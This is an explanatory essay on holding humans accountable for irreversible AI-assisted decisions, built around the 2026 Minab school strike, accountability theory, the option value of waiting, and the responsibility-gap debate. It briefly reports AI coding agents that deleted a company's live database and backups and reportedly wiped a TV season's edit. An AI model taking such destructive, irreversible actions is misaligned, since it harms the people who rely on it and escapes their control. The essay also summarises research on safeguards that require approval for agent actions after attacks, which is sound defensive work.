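# Human accountability for irreversible decisions made with AI, and why it is widely accepted

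## What the principle says and what "accountable" means

Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions is the principle that an identified human must answer for any irreversible decision that an AI system helps to make. People invoke it most often about decisions to kill, because armed forces now use software to find and rank targets, but versions of it also appear in rules for law enforcement, benefit offices and software teams. People disagree about whether answering for a decision means explaining it afterward, setting limits on it beforehand, or making it oneself.

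### The Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to that database.

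The site went into Maven Smart System with its old label. Maven, software from the company Palantir, merges more than 150 data inputs and helps commanders plan strikes. The site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took minutes with Maven. Some people at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data."

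It is still unclear who is accountable for the Minab school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, though he was speaking about the military's AI systems in general (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision in this case too. But the Pentagon had not published its inquiry when he spoke on October 23 (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), so the public does not know which officer approved the target or what that officer checked.

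### Weak, middle and strong versions

Under the weak version of the principle, an identified person must answer for the result afterward. A commander would have to explain the Minab strike to a body entitled to judge it, and could lose a post or stand trial over it. That commander need not have looked at the site, and software could have assembled the entire target list. American law comes closest to this version. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but it places no explicit limits on where AI may enter the "kill chain," the military's term for the steps from identifying a target to striking it.

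The middle version adds that a human sets the limits in advance and can intervene. Under this version, a commander might have ruled before the war that no site could be listed based on old imagery, and someone would have had the time and authority to remove a site. US doctrine already includes a step that could serve as such a limit, called "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The step is optional, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the Iran strikes. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, described something like the middle version at a conference in 2026. He could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, provided humans are confident it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to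 the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

Under the strong version, a human makes each decision. At Minab, an officer would have had to consider this particular site and judge it a lawful target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the language of the strong version before a Senate committee in the spring of 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The number of targets makes this standard hard to meet. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and one officer reviewing them all in that time would have had less than a minute and a half for each. In practice many people shared the work and did part of it in the days before, but the calculation gives an idea of how little consideration an individual decision can get.

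It seems possible to meet the strong version without meeting the weak one, because a rule about who decides does not by itself give anyone the power to make that person explain the decision. If Cooper's general description holds for the Minab strike, a human did decide, but eight months later nobody had explained that decision in public.

### What it takes to be accountable

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens called accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He thought that people had stretched the word to cover almost any virtue in a government, which left no way to establish whether a given official was accountable. The article defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body that may judge the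 actor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

The obligation matters because a general who chooses to give an interview, and chooses what to say in it, is not giving account in this sense. The consequences matter because without them the exchange only supplies information. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since a forum may hear the explanation and approve. They can be formal or informal, from criminal penalties to a minister's resignation to the damage of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. A body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

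The response to Minab includes parts of accountability as Bovens defines it, but no public forum has yet brought them together. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March to ask whether Maven had been used to identify the school and whether a human had verified the target. Lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission has passed judgment, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. But its report is not binding, as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* pointed out. The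 Pentagon's investigators have gathered explanations, which the Pentagon has not released. Officers may be answering privately to their superiors, which would count as accountability under Bovens's definition, but the public cannot observe it.

Publishing the inquiry would help, but Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, since no one in particular has to read what an agency publishes. Control includes the orders, budgets and regulations that direct people's conduct beforehand, whereas accountability in the narrow sense concerns what they have already done. On this reading, the weak version of the principle requires only accountability, and the middle and strong versions also require control. The two still affect each other, because officials who expect hard questions tend to adjust their conduct in advance.

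Any forum that took up Minab would also have to choose whom to call. Targets pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organization to account as a single body, take a hierarchical approach in which the highest official takes the blame outside and deals with subordinates inside, pick any member to stand for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. The principle rules out stopping at the organization, because it requires an identified human, but it leaves open whether that should be the person at the top or the person who contributed most to the decision. The White House's fact sheet on a June 2026 presidential memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), favors the hierarchical approach, with a chain of command that runs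 from the American people through the president to the warfighter. Bovens considers individual accountability fairer when punishment is at stake, since a superior may have had little to do with the act.

An organization can also settle who is accountable before anything happens by naming a person as the decision's owner, with the authority to make it, refuse it or stop it. Without that authority, the owner would be a scapegoat, required to explain a decision they could never have prevented.

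### Cause, blame and liability

Accountability is easy to confuse with causal responsibility, moral blame and legal liability, and in the Minab case they come apart.

There were many causes. Officials described an accumulation of small decisions and pointed to the outdated record, the compressed timetable, and cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Maven's recommendation was also a cause, but that does not make Maven accountable, because no court or committee can require it to justify itself.

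Moral blame depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. By the same account, reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Legal liability is what a court or statute attaches to the act, and it can fall on a state or a company without falling on any individual. The UN mission's finding concerned the United States, not a particular officer.

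Suppose, then, that the officer who approved the target relied on the record in good faith, and that a court later found no crime. That officer would be one cause of the deaths, would deserve little blame and would carry no liability. The officer would still be accountable, with a duty to explain what the approval rested on, and superiors could still decide that someone else should hold the post. (Where no human could have foreseen or controlled what a machine did, so that nobody can fairly take the blame at all, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

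The difference affects how institutions investigate, because an inquiry into what happened can find every cause without holding anyone accountable. The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. AI was not at issue in that attack. The Army's inquiry set out to determine the facts and circumstances, not wrongdoing, and recommended no discipline, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*.

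### Loops, autonomous weapons and agents

Debates about AI in war use another set of terms for how work is divided between person and machine. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts as a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, arguably fits that definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

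A human in the loop corresponds roughly to the strong version of the principle, and a human on the loop to the middle one. Even a fully autonomous weapon can satisfy the weak version if the commander who launched it must answer for what it hits.

These labels describe a way of using a machine as much as the machine itself. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop. Circumstances can also change after a human approves an attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones hunt them one by one, it is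 uncertain whether the commander chose those targets and how far command responsibility would extend.

None of these terms fits Minab well. The AI was in the planning software rather than the missile, and officials said people reviewed its output. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or sending payments, will be even harder to classify. The company Scale AI uses "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and execute actions in several steps, and Just Security finds it unclear where these would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

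### From Wiener to current policy

Warnings against handing responsibility to machines are nearly as old as computing. In 1954, Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote that whoever throws the problem of responsibility on the machine will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind." The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2023) repeated his warning to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*.

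The best-known statement of the idea comes from a page said to belong to an internal IBM training in 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable," and therefore it "must never make a management decision." The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it had reportedly found the page among a parent's work papers and later said that a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times without finding the presentation, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for it is one image and one person's account. IBM's website now attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979," at the head of Bonderud's article *AI decision-making*, but the article adds no evidence. An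 older IBM motto, "Machines should work. People should think," is better documented. O'Toole (2025), in *Motto Origin*, found it in a source from 1968.

The reasoning in the 1979 line has a gap. A computer's inability to be accountable means it must not decide only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. A defender of the weak version would reject that condition and let the computer decide while a manager answers for the decision. IBM's *Accountability*, its current guidance for designers, holds every person involved in creating an AI system accountable for considering its effects, but does not bar the system from any kind of decision. This spreads the duty so widely that it may be hard to say who is accountable for any one decision.

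In 2013, the states party to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. They have not produced a binding treaty, partly because they disagree about definitions. National policy has moved faster, and its wording varies with the decision at stake. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable," but the obligations in that passage concern privacy and civil liberties, not the choice of targets.

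Civilian and technical rules are often more exact. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 makes developers fully accountable for code they produce with AI (the weak version) and requires human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions (the strong version). The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's revised policy also lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy and the reasons are recorded.

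## What makes a decision irreversible, and why that matters

A principle about irreversible decisions needs a narrow definition of "irreversible", because in one sense every decision is irreversible, since lost time can't be recovered. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the example of a person who plays tennis instead of working and can't get that afternoon back. He suggested treating irreversibility as a continuum and asking what it would cost to reverse an effect, not just whether it can be reversed.

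A decision's place on that continuum depends on what people can restore, how soon they can do it, and how much money and effort it takes. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects, or if undoing them would take money or effort out of proportion to the decision. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar test for AI agents: an action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much. An irreversible decision can be minor. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein noted, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

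### Five cases

Killing someone is at the irreversible end of the continuum. A government can pay the family and punish the people responsible, but neither restores anything to the person who died.

A wrongful detention is partly reversible. Release stops the loss from growing, and money may make up for some of it, but the person cannot get back the days spent in custody. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counted a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if the available remedies are not enough. Compensation is much less likely to be enough for a year in prison than for a night in a cell, even if the same kind of mistake led to both.

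An insurer's denial of treatment can be reversible at first and become irreversible later. If the insurer corrects the denial before the illness gets worse, the patient may lose only time. Once the illness has worsened, correcting it may be useless, so how reversible the denial is depends largely on the speed of the appeal.

Whether a deleted database can be recovered depends on its backups. In April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), the same command deleted the recent backups because they were stored on the same volume as the live data. A three-month-old copy survived, and the company rebuilt later bookings by hand from payment histories, calendars and emails. A recent backup stored separately would have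 made the deletion a brief interruption. If no copy survives, the work has to be done again. The makers of a television series may face this after an agent reportedly wiped their finished season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a situation exactly: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent that acted must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Publishing a secret breaks the third condition, and neither a backup nor deleting the post can remove what readers have learned. Some leaks are still easier to remedy than others. The owner of a leaked password can make it worthless by changing it, but nobody can do that for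 an informant's name.

Waghmare and Sufi turned these conditions into five classes of agent action, from "no effect" to "irreversible," and used them to label 536 software tools. (*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades financial actions in a similar way and counts moving funds as irreversible.) The labels are judgments that people can disagree about. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 and were higher for 67. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it.

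Their experiments also show that an action that is easy to undo at first can become hard to undo once other people have built on it. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's change, but it also erased the later writer's work every time.

### The value of waiting

Two economics papers showed why an irreversible decision calls for more caution than a reversible one with the same odds. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied development that destroys a natural area, such as logging a redwood forest. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. The usual method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and build if the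 total was positive. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who does not mind risk, because it ignores the chance to learn more before committing.

Suppose an action yields 10 now and either 60 or minus 80 later, with equal chance. The decision maker will find out which before the later period begins. Never acting yields 0.

- If the action is irreversible, acting now is worth 10 + ½(60) + ½(−80) = 0.
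- Waiting gives up the 10, but the decision maker can then act only if the news is good, which is worth ½(60) + ½(0) = 30.
- If the decision maker can undo the action for free, acting now is worth 10 + ½(60) + ½(0) = 40.

With the same payoffs and odds, it is therefore better to wait if the action is irreversible and to act at once if it is not. For cases in between, where undoing the action costs k, acting now is worth 40 − k/2, so waiting is better once k is above 20. When k is 80, undoing the action costs as much as living with the bad result, and acting now is worth 0 again.

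Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gave a short general proof. Let B₀ be the later benefit of not having the project and B₁ the later benefit of having it. Someone who waits and learns which is better can expect E[max(B₀, B₁)], the average of whichever turns out better. Someone who waits but must choose without learning can expect only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), the better of the two averages. Learning can never leave the decision maker worse off, because they can always ignore what they learn and make the same choice they would have made without it. The difference between the two is the value of learning, which economists call quasi-option value. In the example it is 30 − 0 = 30.

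If no new information arrives, the value of learning is zero. Approval procedures can fail for this reason, because a pause in which nobody looks at anything new just delays the decision. At Minab, another day would have helped only if someone had used it to check the analyst's separate log or get a new image.

Acting now can still be the right choice. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) derives the exact condition. The gain from acting now instead of never must exceed the value of learning plus the value the option to act later would have without learning. In the example, the immediate yield would have to be more than 40, not 10.

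Economists have disagreed about how widely the result applies. The 1974 papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Later work found apparent exceptions when a decision maker can choose how much to invest. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably not important in practice. The original proof covers the decision whether to strike a particular building because that choice is all-or-nothing, unlike the choice of how many targets to hit in a day.

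The proof also does not establish how large the value of waiting is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for cleaner water. Anyone justifying a delay therefore has to say what they expect to learn from it.

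### When a review pays

A review before an action provides information, but it can cost more than that information is worth. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to review when the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent. If the chance of an error is 30%, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss but not when it costs 40%. This rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error and never blocks a sound action.

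To drop those assumptions, let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. The reviewer catches a share d of the errors, so the review prevents an expected loss of p·d·L. It costs c in time and money. The reviewer also wrongly blocks a share f of the sound actions, each worth G, which costs (1 − p)·f·G on average. A review pays when:

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G**

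Suppose 2% of the actions an AI agent proposes are wrong. A review costs $40, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of sound actions, each worth $2,000. The average cost of a review is then $40 + $98 = $138, with more of it coming from blocked actions than from the reviewer's time. Whether the review is worth $138 depends on how large a loss a wrong action would cause and how many wrong actions the reviewer catches.

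| Loss from a wrong action (L) | Share of errors caught (d) | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 60% | $6,000 | $138 | Yes |
| $2,000 | 60% | $24 | $138 | No |
| $500,000 | 1% | $100 | $138 | No |

With a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the loss has to exceed $11,500 for the review to be worth its cost. Irreversibility matters because L is the loss that remains after the best available repair, plus the cost of the repair. Deleting records worth $500,000 is a $500,000 loss if no copy exists, but a $2,000 loss if an engineer can restore them for that price. The same command from the same agent would therefore be worth reviewing at a company with no copy, but not at one that can restore the records for $2,000. The PocketOS case shows how easily a company can misjudge L, since its recent backups did not protect it from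 the error that occurred.

In the last row of the table, the reviewer approves almost everything, perhaps because they trust the system. Even a $500,000 loss does not justify this review, and the organization would do better to replace it with another check.

Other recent work includes some of the same terms. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposed a rule that accounts for errors that remain after review but not for sound actions that review blocks. Lonkar has not tested the rule. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that c should include the delay to other cases in the queue, so a low-risk draft may not be worth reviewing at all. This delay would have been serious on the first day of the Iran war, when extra minutes spent on one target could mean fewer for the rest.

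*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares rules for sending a model's predictions to a reviewer, and counts the reviewer's own misses and false alarms. The model predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The paper weights a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. A rule that sent about 75% of days to a reviewer had an average penalty of 1.24 per day, roughly twice that of a fully automatic rule that took the unequal weights into account (0.60). The rule with the lowest penalty (0.42) sent 31% of days to a reviewer. The weights are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that choosing which cases to review can matter more than reviewing many of them. The paper also proves that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the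 reviewer sees, which in this test meant being right about 93% of the time.

The inequality is harder to apply to a killing because L has to be a number. Sunstein argued that some losses are different in kind from money, so pricing them misdescribes what people lose. The inequality does not require an exact price, only agreement that the loss is above the break-even point, and few people would put a wrongful death below $11,500. But with L as large as $10 million, even a reviewer who caught one error in a thousand would be worth paying for. The inequality compares a review with no review, so passing it does not show that the review is good enough or that the action should go ahead.

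### When delay is irreversible too

The case for waiting assumes that the decision maker can still act later on much the same terms. Sunstein's main criticism of precaution is that this assumption is often false. Cutting fossil fuel use to avoid irreversible climate change may lead a country to build more nuclear plants, which also carry irreversible risks. A rule that forbids irreversible harm could then forbid both choices. Sunstein argued that policymakers often face irreversible risks on every side, and concluded that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are under each option.

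An incoming missile is the clearest military example. If a ship's crew takes longer to review an interception than the missile takes to arrive, the review blocks every sound interception. In the inequality, f is then 1 and G is the value of the ship and everyone aboard, so the review fails by a wide margin. The crew can still check earlier, by testing the system and deciding in advance what it may fire at.

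The argument for waiting when a decision is irreversible supports treating a patient with suspected sepsis before the test results arrive. Treatment looks like the more active choice, but it is more reversible, because a doctor can stop antibiotics if the tests come back negative but cannot bring back a patient who died in the meantime.

These cases limit the argument for waiting but don't refute it, because the calculation already included the losses from delay. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) reaches the same rule for business investment, that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 30 and acting irreversibly was worth 0, so acting at once would be better if delay caused a loss of more than 30. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*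 distinguishes delays that gradually reduce the benefits from delays that miss the opportunity altogether. For a missile, the opportunity is gone within minutes. A building cannot move, so postponing the Minab strike to get a new image may have done little harm, although commanders may have wanted to hit many sites before Iran could respond. Because urgency depends on the target, someone should have to show that a strike on that particular target is urgent.

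### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

A series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result. Suppose a company keeps two copies of a database. Deleting either one is reversible as long as the other exists, so a safeguard that labels every deletion "reversible" would let an agent delete both. The error behind the Minab strike was also reversible for a long time, because staff could have corrected the outdated label at any point before the launch. No single step before then had to look like a decision to hit a school.

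*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (such as transmitting an authorization to release a weapon). When the total reaches a set limit, the agent must stop until a human authorizes it to continue. The agent must also show the operator its planned sequence of actions, so that the operator can see where they lead. This budget should catch a series of partly irreversible actions, but it would miss a series of actions that each score 0, unless the scores depend on the agent's earlier actions.

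Waghmare and Sufi tested a safeguard that does change in this way. Once an agent has read data, the safeguard treats any later action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to records of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The safeguard would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval only nine more times than the simpler rule. However, all 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. The records also cannot show whether a person would have refused the action.

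### Whether the checker must be human

The argument supports waiting when there is something to learn, and checking when the check prevents more loss than it causes, but it doesn't show that the checker has to be human. Any checker has its own values of c, d and f, whether it is an officer, a second AI system or a program that compares two databases. Some useful protections involve no judgment, such as a cloud provider keeping deleted data for a week.

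*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked AI drafts for errors. Looking up one line took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, though it did not follow the formula exactly. It caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The task was narrow and the experimenters had planted the errors, so we can't infer from it how an AI reviewer would do on a target list. But it shows that a machine can do the kind of checking that the inequality justifies.

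Human reviewers may catch very little if they see only the outdated record that the software used. At Minab, automatically comparing that record with the analyst's separate log might have done more than another person's approval. Someone who wants the checker to be human therefore needs evidence that people catch errors machines miss, or a reason that does not depend on error rates.

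## The arguments for requiring a human to answer, and the objections

People who want a human to answer for irreversible decisions usually give one of four reasons: the threat of consequences makes people careful, victims deserve an explanation, respect for the person killed requires human judgment, and public power must trace back to people whom citizens can remove from office. Only the first depends on error rates, and the four reasons support different versions of the principle.

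### Incentives

The incentive argument has three premises: people take more care when they could lose their job, money or freedom over a bad outcome; more care leads to fewer wrong decisions; and an AI system has nothing of its own to lose. If all three are true, the threat has to fall on a person. Vallor applied similar reasoning to companies, telling the Senate committee that legislators who want to change a company's behavior should change its incentives, because arguing with it or shaming it will not work. In war, the threat includes prosecution. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) warned in *Killer robots* that if nobody can identify who is responsible for a war crime, nobody can be prosecuted for it, with disastrous consequences for how armies fight.

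The size of the incentive depends on how likely the consequences are. Suppose an extra hour of checking cuts the chance of a wrong strike from 2% to 1%, and an officer faces a 5% chance of punishment after a wrong strike. The extra hour then lowers the officer's risk of punishment by one in 2,000. An officer who cared only about punishment would do the check only if avoiding punishment was worth more than 2,000 hours of work. If punishment always followed a wrong strike, the figure would be 100 hours. Most officers have better motives, but the calculation shows why naming an accountable person changes little if nobody calls on that person to explain.

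The threat of punishment can also make people too cautious. An officer who risks punishment for ordering a wrong strike, but not for refusing a sound one, has a reason to refuse both.

This argument mainly supports the weak version of the principle, because it relies on the prospect of answering afterward to make people careful. It also supports the middle version when setting limits in advance is the best way to avoid errors. It gives no special reason for a person to make each decision, and fining a company might work as well as threatening an individual.

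### What victims are owed

Sparrow wrote that grieving relatives "are entitled to an answer as to why they died," which includes knowing who is responsible and what their reasons were. The argument is that whoever takes a life owes the relatives a justification, and that only someone who acted for reasons, not software, can give one. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), distinguishes a justification from a report. An eyewitness can say what happened, but a person who answers for an action explains what good they saw in it. An investigator could tell the parents in Minab that a database was out of date, but a commander would have to tell them why that evidence had seemed good enough to fire on.

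How much this argument requires depends on which reasons the relatives have a right to hear. If they have a right to hear why someone chose to attack this building, then someone must have considered this building, as the strong version requires. If they only have a right to hear why a commander relied on a list that software had compiled, the weak version is enough. Some people would add that the relatives deserve someone to blame, but that is harder to guarantee because everyone involved may have acted reasonably.

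The argument also affects who should hear the explanation. Officers who answer only to their superiors, in private, may still have a strong incentive to take care, but the relatives get no explanation.

### The moral status of killing

Sparrow also argues that an army shows an enemy minimal respect only if someone accepts responsibility for the decision to take that enemy's life. Otherwise, he says, it treats its enemies "like vermin." He likewise objected to anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Many critics of autonomous weapons go further and argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates the victim's dignity, because a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life.

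Sparrow later found in *Robots and respect* that the foundations of this argument were weaker than critics had sometimes claimed. Its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander is using the robot to kill, whether that is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow still thought this was enough to justify a ban. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal, argued that autonomous weapons do not differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew, for example, may never know who is under the shell. This comparison is a problem for anyone who thinks that respect requires a person to consider each victim, unless they are willing to condemn artillery too.

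Only this one of the four arguments leads directly to the strong version. It is also the narrowest, because it does not apply to deleted databases or denied insurance claims. Even the procedure at Minab may not be wrong under this argument, since officials say that people reviewed the software's output. Anyone who relies on the argument would have to explain how much thought a reviewer must give a target for the review to count as respect.

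### Democratic authority

Vallor also testified that a free people may not justifiably be subject to powers that determine their basic liberties if they have no say over those powers and the powers do not answer to them. Killing or imprisoning someone in a state's name exercises such a power. Citizens can vote out a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but citizens cannot vote out an AI system such as Maven. Every use of the power must therefore trace back to someone citizens can remove, directly or through the people they elect.

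The weak version satisfies this argument as long as the person who answers can be removed. That person can be far from the decision. A defense secretary would do, and might be a better choice than a targeting officer whom voters have never heard of. However, an official who lets software decide without limits has little to explain except that choice, which is a reason to prefer the middle version. Voters also need to know what happened, and they cannot judge a strike while the inquiry into it is secret.

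The argument's main weakness is that it protects only people who can vote. Vallor's principle seems to cover anyone whose liberty is at stake, but the parents in Minab can't enforce it through American elections, so their claim to an answer has to rest on what the people who killed their children owe them.

### The responsibility gap

The four arguments assume that some human can fairly answer for what an AI system does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no such person when the machine can learn.

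Matthias started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

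A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove the problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

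Sparrow applied the same reasoning to weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and they cannot control a system that learns, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow thought commanders can be held responsible for artillery that lands off target, because they accept that risk when they fire it, but not for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because their orders no longer determine what it does. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concluded that it is unethical to use a weapon if nobody can typically be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

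Human approval does not necessarily settle who is responsible. Sparrow described a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because software has marked it as hostile, and asked whether the pilot is responsible if the software was wrong. What happened at Minab is closer to this case than to that of the autonomous aircraft, because the people involved relied on information that a system had assembled.

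But the Minab strike probably did not create a responsibility gap. The error came from an old record that people could have corrected, not from something Maven had learned on its own. Several people seem able to explain their part in the strike.

### Answering without control

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who replied to Matthias and Sparrow by whether they believe there is a responsibility gap and whether it worries them. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's premise that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Peter Königs accepts that there may be gaps but sees little reason for concern. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome them.

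This disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate repeats an older one over the significance of attitudes such as resentment. If a responsible person is someone whom others can fairly resent, there may well be no one responsible for a harm that nobody foresaw. Such gaps are much rarer if a responsible person is someone who can be asked to justify what they did.

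Kiener defends a view of the second kind, in which a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful truck driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The parents can still ask the driver to explain what happened, and it would be callous for him to reply that it had nothing to do with him. He can avoid blame by showing that he took proper care.

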